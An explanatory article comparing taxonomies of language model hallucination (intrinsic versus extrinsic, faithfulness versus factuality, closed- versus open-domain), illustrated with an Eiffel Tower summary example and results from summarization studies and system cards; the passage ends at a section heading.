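# Taxonomies of language model hallucination: intrinsic, extrinsic, faithfulness and factuality

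## What a taxonomy of hallucination has to decide

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for language model output that reads well but is false or has no basis in the material the model was supposed to work from. Those are two different faults, and most of the disagreement about the word comes from treating them as one. Anyone who classifies hallucinations has to decide what to check the output against and which results of that check count as hallucination.

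Fluent text can be wrong because a language model's initial training rewards likely continuations. This favours true statements only to the extent that they are common in the training text, which is too large for anyone to vet. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the training sets of small, openly available models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens (words and word pieces). Wikipedia comes to about 6 billion tokens, or some 0.3 per cent of the smallest of those sets. Most of the rest comes from the web, which includes rumours and forum arguments. When the training text barely covers a subject, the model can still write about it just as grammatically. Later stages of training push models towards accurate answers, but Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, still describe hallucination as a persistent problem in the most advanced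 models.

### From useful effect to error

The word "hallucination" entered computing as a name for something useful. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to build a neural network that could clean up noisy fingerprint images. The first step, which Mjolsness called "hallucination", was a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes. The network would then learn to turn a real, smudged print into the matching clean one.

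Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged tiny pictures of faces, like those from surveillance cameras. Their algorithm learned from photographs what faces look like and used that knowledge to fill in missing detail. It could build a 96 by 128 pixel image from a few 12 by 16 pixel images, and they described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". It added eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. On photographs of other things, mostly outdoor scenes, the algorithm did worse than an ordinary enlargement method that uses no knowledge of faces. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term, though Mjolsness's thesis is more than a decade older.

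In machine translation, "hallucination" was at first a neutral technical term. *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation* (Deng and Byrne, 2005) used a yes-or-no "hallucination" variable to record whether a phrase in the translation came from a word in the original or from none. Translators often insert phrases with no source word, and the variable did not mark these as mistakes. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) instead applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material", and warned that these destroy users' trust.

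*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example from German-to-English translation. The German sentence meant that one can detect something only with more rigorous controls, but the model's translation began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

Image captioning research began using "hallucination" to mean an error at about the same time. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) uses a captioning model that wrongly mentioned a bench as its standard example. The paper also introduced CHAIR, a metric that gives the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. If a caption lists a man, a dog and a bench, and the picture has no bench, the score is one third. A second version gives the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. Neither version penalizes omissions,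 which the paper defends on the grounds that a caption is a summary and human judges care more about correctness than detail.

In all of these cases the program had an input, and "hallucination" meant output that went beyond it or away from it. Chatbots loosened that tie. When the company Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". That definition mentions no input at all. The word stayed the same while the thing to check against moved from a document to the world. (Some computer scientists, Mary Shaw among them, would rather drop the word altogether, since it makes software sound like a mind and its errors like quirks. The rival terms, such as "confabulation" and "fabrication", leave open the same question of what to check against.)

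### Source, world and training data

The *reference* is whatever a checker compares the output with. Liu and colleagues show that the choice of reference can determine whether an output counts as a hallucination, even when researchers agree on the facts. Suppose someone gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

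One of the three references in use is the *source*, the text or data that the user or the system supplies for the task. It may be an article to summarize, a sentence to translate, a table of match results, an image to caption or the earlier turns of a conversation. Its great advantage is that it is finite and the checker has it.

Another is the *world*. Brunello describes "world knowledge" as what people commonly consider true, regardless of what the source text contains, and adds that people do not always agree on it. In practice, a person or program checks a sentence against an encyclopedia, a database or search results rather than the world itself, and any gaps or mistakes in that reference carry over into the check.

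The last possible reference is the *training data*, the text from which the model learned. Its appeal is that it seems fair, because a model can hardly reproduce a fact it was never trained on. Liu and colleagues report that HalluLens (2025), a set of standard tests, judges one class of hallucination against the training data. But this is very hard to do in practice. Brunello points out that no one has a precise way to map what a model has absorbed, short of asking it questions and checking the answers by hand. Researchers dispute which of the three references should count, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

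### Supported, contradicted, unsupported

Once the reference is fixed, a statement can relate to it in three ways. The reference *supports* the statement if the statement follows from it, and *contradicts* the statement if the two cannot both be true. If neither holds, the statement is *unsupported*. Brunello gives the example of a source sentence stating that apples can be green, yellow or red. "The apples could only be blue" contradicts it. "All apples are delicious!" is unsupported, since the source contains nothing about taste. Ji and colleagues call contradicted output "intrinsic" hallucination and unsupported output "extrinsic" hallucination.

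A statement can be supported without using the same words, as long as it follows, which may take a step of inference or arithmetic. Each of these relations applies to a single claim, not a whole answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a company whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. In the model's summary, the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. That sentence gets the figure right and the comparison wrong, so a checker who gives it a single label can't record both.

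### A tower with the wrong height

A small example makes it possible to compare the taxonomies on equal terms. A model receives this note as its source:

"The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, two years after work began. It is 500 metres tall."

The note gives the wrong height for the tower, which is actually 330 metres tall. A user asks the model to summarize the note. The five sentences it produces relate to the source and to the world as follows.

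| Sentence | Relation to the source | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Work began in 1889. | Contradicted: two years before 1889 is 1887 | False: work began in 1887 |
| (B) The tower is in Paris. | Unsupported | True |
| (C) Victor Hugo designed it. | Unsupported | False: engineers at Gustave Eiffel's company did, with an architect |
| (D) It is 500 metres tall. | Supported | False |
| (E) It is 330 metres tall. | Contradicted | True |

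Sentence A attaches a date from the note to the wrong event. The year 1887 is not in the note, so a checker has to do the subtraction to see the conflict. A person who had only the note could not work out the city in sentence B or the designer in sentence C, so B and C have the same relation to the source, although B is true and C is absurd. B may look supported because nearly every reader already knows where the Eiffel Tower stands.

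### Faithful and factual

Two of the most common terms in this literature name the table's two columns. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, and *factuality* is agreement with facts about the world. Usage varies even for these terms, and Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, which gives both words the same meaning. They keep the two terms separate, following a 2020 paper on summarization by Joshua Maynez and colleagues, to distinguish knowledge of the source from knowledge of the world.

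The tower example shows why it is useful to separate faithfulness from factuality, since every combination of the two occurs. Sentence D is faithful but false, E is true but unfaithful, and A is both unfaithful and false. None of the five sentences is both faithful and true, but a summary that simply gave 1889 as the year of completion would be. Sentence B is true and doesn't contradict the note, but the note doesn't support it. Whether B is unfaithful depends on whether a faithful summary must add nothing to its source or only avoid contradicting it. The same question applies to C, which is false.

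Evidence that a model is faithful therefore cannot show that it is factual, or vice versa. A model that copied its source word for word would be perfectly faithful but would repeat every error in it.

### Why the kinds need separate treatment

Finding or preventing language models' mistakes takes more than one word for all of them, though one word is enough to warn people that models make mistakes.

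A program that compares each sentence with the note will flag A, B, C and E and pass D. It can't tell B from C, and it flags E even though E gives the correct height. A program that looks things up in an encyclopedia will flag A, C and D and pass B and E. Both programs work correctly, but the first checks whether a sentence is supported by the note and the second checks whether it is true. The first is also much easier to build, which Brunello sees as a reason why early work on causes and remedies concentrated on hallucination relative to a given context.

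Different failures also have different causes, as experiments on translation show directly. Raunak and colleagues started with 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences and added 21,000 mismatched pairs. A model trained on the clean data properly translated a German test sentence about an unpleasant situation. When the mismatched pairs combined each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones, the model translated the test sentence as a football player's remark about a victory. When they combined each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, the model produced rambling, almost looping text about "the us" and "the past".

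Raunak and colleagues also studied a failure that does not require mismatched training pairs, in which a translation collapses when a single common word is added to the front of the input. They suspected memorization, which they measured by how much worse models translated a training sentence when it was left out of their training. Of the 100 most memorized sentences, 51 collapsed this way, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences. With the crudest measure of memorization, the counts were 8 and 4. A developer who removed every mismatched pair from the training data would still have no reason to expect this second failure to go away.

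The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Brunello, drawing on an earlier classification, separates errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge from errors caused by misreading the documents the model is given. Better documents may fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but they will do little if the model misreads them, as happened with sentence A. For sentence D, the note itself needs correcting.

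How much this matters depends on the task. Ji and colleagues find very little tolerance for hallucination in summarization, where an unsupported addition to a patient's record could be dangerous, and more in open-ended conversation, where users also want to be engaged. A tourist chatting about Paris will not mind sentence B, but an editor who asked only for a summary of the note might object to it.

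The same ambiguity affects reported hallucination rates. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The figure has no definite meaning unless the report states what the outputs were checked against, and it may not carry over to another task. If a developer retrained the tower model to write D in place of E, its hallucination count would fall by one when checked against the note but rise by one when checked against the tape measure.

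## Judging output against the source document

People who evaluate summaries usually check them against the source document rather than against the facts. They count a departure from the source as a hallucination even if it is true. The main terms for this view come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), which studied one-sentence news summaries. Under their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it includes a span of words that the input document does not support.

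Maynez and colleagues then sort the unsupported spans by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination takes terms or ideas from the document and misrepresents them. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen as their candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called Goldsmith a "Former London mayoral candidate". The article covers the candidacy but does not confirm that he was a *former* candidate, so the phrase is intrinsic. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel. The election year, "2016", is also extrinsic, even though one system and the BBC's own journalist both supplied it correctly.

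Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations have different causes. A model that represents the document poorly would misstate what it contains. A model that makes too little use of the document while writing would behave more like one generating text without a source, and add things.

### Five hundred BBC articles

To find out how common each kind was, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. They had four systems summarize each article. PTGen could copy words straight from the article, and TConvS2S used an older type of network than the transformers behind today's chatbots. TranS2S was a transformer trained only on XSum, and BertS2S had the same design but started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. With the journalists' own sentences,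 this made 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each one beside its article, marked the unfaithful words and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic.

The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators gave the same label to at least one word. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
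| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

Even the best system, BertS2S, hallucinated in nearly three quarters of its summaries, and the journalists did so slightly more often. An XSum "summary" is really the sentence that introduces the article, and it often includes facts that the journalist knew but did not repeat in the rest of the article. A system trained on some 200,000 such pairs learns to add details too, but it often has to invent them.

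The annotators agreed fairly well when they labelled words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed more, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.91, when they later judged whether summaries were true. Checking against the source requires deciding what a reader could infer from it, and people decide this differently.

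Maynez and colleagues also looked for an automatic replacement for the annotators. The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with the journalist's version. They compared it with a textual entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The classifier's scores tracked the annotators' judgments of faithfulness more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.431 against 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words. Neither correlation is high, but the gap makes sense because ROUGE rewards similarity to the journalist's summary, which usually includes information that isn't in the article. A summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already become mayor still received a ROUGE score of 45.7 out of 100.

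A system could get a perfect entailment score by copying an article's first sentence, because an article always entails its own sentences. Researchers still use entailment to measure faithfulness. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical trials, defines a summary's faithfulness as the share of its sentences that a classifier gives more than a 50 per cent probability of following from the trial record.

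### Whether true additions count

An addition can be correct, as "2016" was. Maynez and colleagues call correct information that is not in the document a *factual hallucination*, which can be intrinsic or extrinsic. For example, if an article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of the President but never connects the two, a journalist who then writes "President Obama" has produced an intrinsic hallucination that is true.

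Maynez and colleagues wanted to allow such additions because people who summarize a text use their own words and draw on what they know. A good sports report, for example, shows an understanding of the game. Maynez and colleagues argued that "hallucinations in summarization are acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided the result fits both the document and background knowledge, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

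Requiring a summary to match its source can introduce errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a correction program that looked for names and numbers in a summary that were missing from the article, and tried replacing them with ones that appeared there. One summary correctly gave the German chancellor Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article did not contain that number, so the program changed it to 39.

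The argument against tolerating additions is that nobody can verify them from the source, so a reader with only the source can't tell the true sentence B about the Eiffel Tower from the false sentence C. Ji and colleagues grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but report that most researchers treat additions with caution for this reason. Medical work tends to be strict. *AgenticSum* (2026), which covers summaries of clinical notes, tells the model that marks hallucinations to ignore clinical knowledge and plausible inference and to treat the note as the only truth. A busy doctor might not question a diagnosis that fits the patient but appears nowhere in the note.

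The 2020 results also suggested that a system's additions were usually false. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each of the 1,869 system summaries containing a hallucination was true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, and the figures in their appendix put the share at about 94 per cent for the four systems together. They also state that over 90 per cent of BertS2S's hallucinations, intrinsic and extrinsic combined, were erroneous, but the appendix figures put that share at about 89 per cent. In the appendix, 73.1 per cent of BertS2S's summaries contained a hallucination, and 7.8 per cent contained one but were still true.

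These percentages somewhat overstate how often additions were wrong. The annotators judged whole summaries, so a correct "2016" counted as erroneous if the same sentence got Goldsmith's name wrong. A summary also counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. The argument from error rates weakens as models learn more about the world, and BertS2S, the only one of the four with general pretraining, already had the most true additions. The argument from verification holds however good the model is, at least for readers who can check only against the source.

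### Rates since 2020

The rates in the table describe older, small systems trained to imitate journalists' opening sentences. Current models do much better when a user asks them to keep to a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025) introduced a test, FACTS Grounding, in which a model receives a document and a request and must write a long answer based on the document. An answer passes if it is consistent with both. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the test has 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and three language models as judges. The best early score was 83.6 per cent, by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The documents, tasks and judges all differ from those behind the 2020 rates, so the whole difference in scores can't be counted as progress. Still, unfaithful output was the normal result in 2020, and it is now a minority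 of a leading model's answers.

Another measure, FaithJudge, has a language model read a few answers that people have annotated and then judge a new answer to the same source. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge's verdicts match human labels much better than those of a judge without such examples or a model trained only to detect hallucinations.

The 2020 annotations are still used, although the systems they describe are outdated. *Thomson* (2026) uses 1,250 of the annotated summaries to test whether a new model can detect unfaithful ones.

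### From misuse to contradiction

Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", citing Maynez and colleagues among their sources for the division, but changed the test. In their survey, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. The classification depends on how the finished claim relates to the source and no longer on where the model found its material.

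Some cases change label under Ji and colleagues' definitions, including Maynez and colleagues' own example. "Former London mayoral candidate" is intrinsic in Maynez and colleagues' sense because it misuses material from the article. It is extrinsic in Ji and colleagues' sense because it can be neither confirmed nor contradicted from the article. "President Obama" also changes from intrinsic to extrinsic.

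Other errors are extrinsic under the 2020 definition but intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues, who follow the 2020 definition, describe an article that dated Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN Secretary-General to 21 June 2011 and a model's summary that dated it to 2007. They call the error extrinsic because "2007" appears nowhere in the article, but it is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues because it conflicts with the article's date. The survey's first example of an intrinsic hallucination is similar. The source dates the US drug regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary dates it to 2021. This error would be extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' test because 2021 does not appear in the source passage.

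Contradiction is easier to check than origin because it requires only the source and the output. Judging where a claim came from can require guessing what happened inside the model. For example, sentence A says work on the tower started in 1889, and the model might have taken that year from the note or from something it read in training. Existing tools are also suited to checking for contradiction, since an entailment classifier already sorts claims into those that follow from the source, those that conflict with it, and those that do neither.

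Sorting errors by origin is more useful to someone who wants to repair a summary. A program can search for names that are not in the article without understanding it, but noticing a name from the article in the wrong place takes some comprehension. In a sample of 95 summaries that Chen and colleagues' program had changed, the share with extrinsic hallucinations, in the 2020 sense, fell from 71.7 to 9.2 per cent. The share with intrinsic ones rose from 1.7 to 29.1 per cent, because the program sometimes inserted the wrong name from the article. Sorting by contradiction would not have separated the errors the program removed from those it introduced.

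### A source for every task

Ji and colleagues wanted the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to cover every kind of text generation, so they let the meaning of "source" vary with the task. For a system that turns tables into prose, the source is the table. One such system produced an intrinsic hallucination when it gave the Houston Rockets' record as 18 wins and 4 losses, because the table listed 5 losses. For a chatbot, the source is the conversation so far, along with any reference passages the system has. If the input describes a hotel as moderately priced, "high price range" is an intrinsic hallucination and "in san diego" is an extrinsic one.

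The idea of a source document is broadest in question answering. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this task, and observed that most of the work treated world knowledge as the source. Their examples use Wikipedia pages. One model described the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". Wikipedia describes it as an index of 30 companies, so they class the answer as intrinsic. Another model defined a Sadducee, a member of an ancient Jewish group, as a deceitful person. They class this answer as extrinsic because they could not verify it from the source documents.

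This keeps one vocabulary for everything, but it removes the distinction Ji and colleagues draw elsewhere in the survey between what the source contains and what is true of the world. If the world is treated as the source, an intrinsic hallucination is a factual mistake, and whether a claim is extrinsic can depend on what Wikipedia's editors chose to include.

The survey also uses its terms inconsistently in places. In one example, a chatbot's source passage names the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, but the chatbot writes that it likes "Roger Nadal". Ji and colleagues call this intrinsic, though it looks more like a misuse of the source than a contradiction of it. In a section on future research, they describe a hallucination as intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it does not exist in the source. By that description, the 2021 date for the Ebola vaccine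 would be both.

### Looser uses of the pair

Ji and colleagues' sense is now common. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, adopts it and repeats the point that extrinsic content is often accurate. Some papers get the history wrong, however. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) credit the contradiction test to Maynez and colleagues, who did not use it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by crediting Ji and colleagues with inventing the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction.

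Small changes in wording can also change what counts as an extrinsic hallucination. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes Ji and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations as "unverifiable fabrications", which excludes true additions such as sentence B. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines extrinsic hallucinations as those that "lack support from verifiable knowledge". Anyone can verify that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so B is not a hallucination under that definition.

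Some papers count inconsistency within the answer itself as intrinsic hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites Ji and colleagues for the idea that intrinsic hallucination arises from "internal inconsistency". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes both contradictions of the input and self-contradictions, such as a summary that gives someone's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975. Cossio's extrinsic category combines three tests: the text is inconsistent with the training data, the input neither supports nor refutes it, and it introduces things that do not exist. "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885" may well meet all three, but sentence B meets only the second. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), like HalluLens, defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data alone.

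Other writers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe the causes of hallucinations. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) traces intrinsic hallucinations to a mismatch between the facts and what the model has learned, and extrinsic ones to a lack of outside knowledge. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, refer to "intrinsic (model-driven) or extrinsic (knowledge-driven) factors". They attribute this distinction to a survey by Huang and colleagues, which is better known for replacing the two terms with factuality and faithfulness.

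Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the literature uses the terms differently and set definitions only for their own experiments. They define intrinsic hallucination as an error of interpretation or reasoning, and extrinsic hallucination as an unsupported addition. This is sensible, but readers can't compare "extrinsic hallucination rates" from two papers without first checking what each one counted.

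### The tower under both schemes

Here are the five Eiffel Tower sentences again, with the labels they would get under the 2020 definitions and the survey's.

| Sentence | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Work began in 1889. | Intrinsic: misuses a date from the note | Intrinsic: contradicts the note |
| (B) The tower is in Paris. | Extrinsic, but factual | Extrinsic |
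| (C) Victor Hugo designed it. | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| (D) It is 500 metres tall. | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| (E) It is 330 metres tall. | Extrinsic: 330 is not in the note | Intrinsic: contradicts the note |

Only E gets different labels. The number 330 does not appear in the note, just as "2007" does not appear in the article about Ban Ki-moon, and it conflicts with the note's figure of 500.

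Sentence E also exposes a gap in the 2020 study. It is correct and the note does not contain it, so it meets the study's definition of a factual hallucination. But Maynez and colleagues told annotators to treat any summary that contradicted its document as not factual, which makes E an error. The rule probably did little harm with BBC articles, which are mostly right, but it fails when the source is wrong, as the note is about the tower's height.

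## Judging output against the world and the user's request

People often ask a chatbot a question without supplying a source document. If someone asks who designed the Eiffel Tower and the model answers "Victor Hugo", the answer contradicts no source, but most people would still call it a hallucination. To cover such cases, a definition has to allow answers to be checked against facts outside the prompt.

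### Closed and open domains in the GPT-4 report

The main definition of hallucination in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is close to the source-based one. It covers "content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". A footnote distinguishes two types. In a *closed-domain hallucination*, the user tells the model to use only the information in a given context, and the model makes up something extra. OpenAI's example is a summary that includes information missing from the article. In an *open-domain hallucination*, the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input.

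OpenAI's reason for concern about hallucination also favours a wide definition. Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who find a model reliable on familiar subjects start to trust it on unfamiliar ones. They often have no document to check the answer against.

OpenAI's terms "closed-domain" and "open-domain" classify hallucinations by the task the user set, whereas Ji and colleagues use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to classify them by how they relate to the source. Summarizing the note about the Eiffel Tower is a closed-domain task, but it can produce both sentence A, which contradicts the note and is therefore intrinsic, and sentence C, which the note neither supports nor contradicts and is therefore extrinsic. If the user instead asks who designed the tower without providing the note, the same sentence C becomes an open-domain hallucination.

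The footnote doesn't cover cases that fall between the two situations. For example, a user might supply an article and ask whether its figures are right, which invites the model to use outside knowledge. If the model then invents a fact, it hasn't broken an instruction to keep to the article, nor has it answered without reference to an input.

### A remedy for each kind

To measure closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI used both GPT-4 itself and people to judge the outputs. For open-domain hallucinations, it collected real outputs that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed them and, where possible, built a "factual" set to compare new answers with.

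The launch version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The tests and judges differed, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 improved more at keeping to a text than at getting facts right. OpenAI also reports the closed-domain gain without the underlying scores, so the 29 points could be a rise from 30 to 59 per cent or from 70 to 99.

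OpenAI used a different method to reduce each kind of hallucination in training. Both methods supplied pairs of answers to a reward model, which learns to score answers and then guides the main model's training. For open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual, and added labelled comparisons between answers.

For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 produced the training data itself:

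1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. It received the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations.
3. If it listed any, it rewrote the answer without them.
4. It checked the new answer in the same way. If the list was now empty, OpenAI kept the old and new answers as a pair. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times.

This is feasible because the prompt contains the reference. A model that has learned the wrong designer for the Eiffel Tower can still detect that the note doesn't mention Victor Hugo. Without the note, it would probably miss its own mistake. However, GPT-4 wrote the answers, corrected them and helped to grade the result, so a type of hallucination it could not detect might survive all three stages unless the human judges caught it.

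OpenAI reports that its remedies raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 30 per cent for an earlier version to around 60 per cent. But TruthfulQA's questions come with no source text, so this result is evidence only about open-domain hallucinations.

### OpenAI's recent tests

OpenAI's later tests focus on factual mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The August version answered 46 per cent correctly and hallucinated on 49 per cent, while the October version answered 44 per cent correctly and hallucinated on 52 per cent. The models presumably declined to answer the few remaining questions, so a hallucination on this test is more or less a wrong answer.

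The "Hallucinations" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a single test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI gives the new model the same conversations and records whether it makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was widest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, uses the same heading for its test.

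These conversations are harder than normal use, and OpenAI warns against treating the error rates as typical of everyday use. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test is unlikely to include plausible falsehoods on obscure subjects, an effect OpenAI does not discuss. The cases also come from the failures of older models, so the test may understate the error rate of a new model that fails in different places.

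### Factuality and faithfulness as two families

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023) builds on Ji and colleagues' work but replaces the intrinsic/extrinsic pair with categories meant to cover everything people now do with these models. Huang, Yu and colleagues argue that the older categories suited systems built for one task, such as summarization. Chatbots take on any task, users expect them to follow instructions, and their hallucinations are mostly factual errors.

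The new scheme divides hallucinations into two families. *Factuality hallucination* is a discrepancy between the output and verifiable facts about the world. *Faithfulness hallucination* is a departure from the user's input or an inconsistency within the output. The table gives the survey's example of each type.

| Type | Output | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction: entity error | Edison developed the first practical telephone | Alexander Graham Bell did |
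| Factual contradiction: relation error | Edison invented the light bulb | Edison improved earlier designs |
| Factual fabrication: unverifiability | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger | No evidence that the animal existed |
| Factual fabrication: overclaim | The tower is widely recognized as the start of green architecture | No broad agreement on this |
| Instruction inconsistency | "The capital of France is Paris" | The user wanted the question translated into Spanish |
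| Context inconsistency | The Nile rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa | The supplied passage gives the Great Lakes region |
| Logical inconsistency | 2x = 8, so x = 3 | Half of 8 is 4 |

The strongest case for separating factuality errors from faithfulness errors is that they point to different causes. Huang and colleagues trace many factual errors to gaps in what a model has learned. In one example, a model attributes the rare disease phenylketonuria to the gene for haemoglobin, when the faulty gene is PAH. They trace some faithfulness errors to the model giving too much weight to the words it has just produced and too little to the user's text, especially in long answers.

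Factual contradiction and factual fabrication are much like Ji and colleagues' intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, except that output is checked against the world's records instead of the source. A true claim can therefore count as a fabrication if no record exists to verify it, as would happen if a model correctly guessed the birthday of an obscure medieval farmer.

The finer divisions are less reliable. The telephone example is classed as an entity error because replacing Edison with Bell corrects it. But Edison did improve the telephone, so changing "developed" to "improved" would also correct the sentence, and the mistake would then be classed as a relation error.

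The light bulb example can be added to the five Eiffel Tower sentences as sentence F: "Edison invented the light bulb." The survey uses it twice and explains the error differently each time. It first lists F as a relation error because Edison did not invent the bulb. F reappears as an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that a model repeats because it is common in the training data, this time with the explanation that Edison was not the *sole* inventor. A checker who took "invented" to mean "produced the first practical version" might not object to F, so checking it against the historical record also requires deciding what it means.

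### Where a true addition belongs

Sentence B, which puts the tower in Paris, is true, so it can't be a factuality hallucination. Its claim isn't in the note, and whether that makes it a faithfulness hallucination depends on which part of the survey one follows.

Huang and colleagues define context inconsistency as output that is unfaithful to the context the user provided, and in their Nile example the output contradicts that context. They restate the older definition of extrinsic hallucination as output that one cannot verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". Any encyclopedia can verify B, so these passages suggest that B is harmless.

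Their discussion of social bias suggests the opposite. In one example, a model summarizes a news item about a Dr Kim who has published a paper on quantum computing, and adds that Kim is from South Korea. Huang and colleagues treat the addition as an error without considering whether it might be true. In a similar example, a model assumes that a nurse is a woman although the user's text gives no gender, which they explicitly call context inconsistency. By that standard B is also a hallucination, because the model filled a gap from general knowledge.

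The scheme would be clearer with separate types for output that contradicts the context and output that adds to it. That would bring back the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction inside the faithfulness family, which may be why the survey doesn't separate them, but the distinction is still needed for summaries.

### Whether bad algebra is hallucination

The equation in the table is 2x + 3 = 11. The model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x is 3. (The survey's main text gives the model's wrong answer as 4, which is actually the right one.)

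There is a case for counting contradictions between steps of an answer's reasoning as hallucinations. Like other hallucinations, they are fluent and look authoritative. A reader can find them without consulting anything outside the answer, and a person who relies on a long chain of reasoning needs to know whether its steps agree.

But the model has made a division error, without inventing anything or misreporting a source. OpenAI lists hallucinating facts and making reasoning errors as separate weaknesses of GPT-4. The distinction is useful because a calculator would fix the algebra but not the claim about the Parisian tiger. Huang and colleagues also list "reasoning failure" among the causes of hallucination, so their scheme treats faulty reasoning as both a cause and a type. Self-contradiction seems worth keeping as a category for cases where a model gives two incompatible accounts of the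 same thing, but "reasoning error" is a more informative label for an ordinary arithmetic slip.

Including instruction inconsistency broadens the term "hallucination" further. If a user asks for a translation and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the reply is true, and its only fault is that it isn't the translation the user requested. The example belongs in a taxonomy meant to list every way a model can fail its user, but not in one meant to warn people about made-up information.

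### Three kinds of conflict

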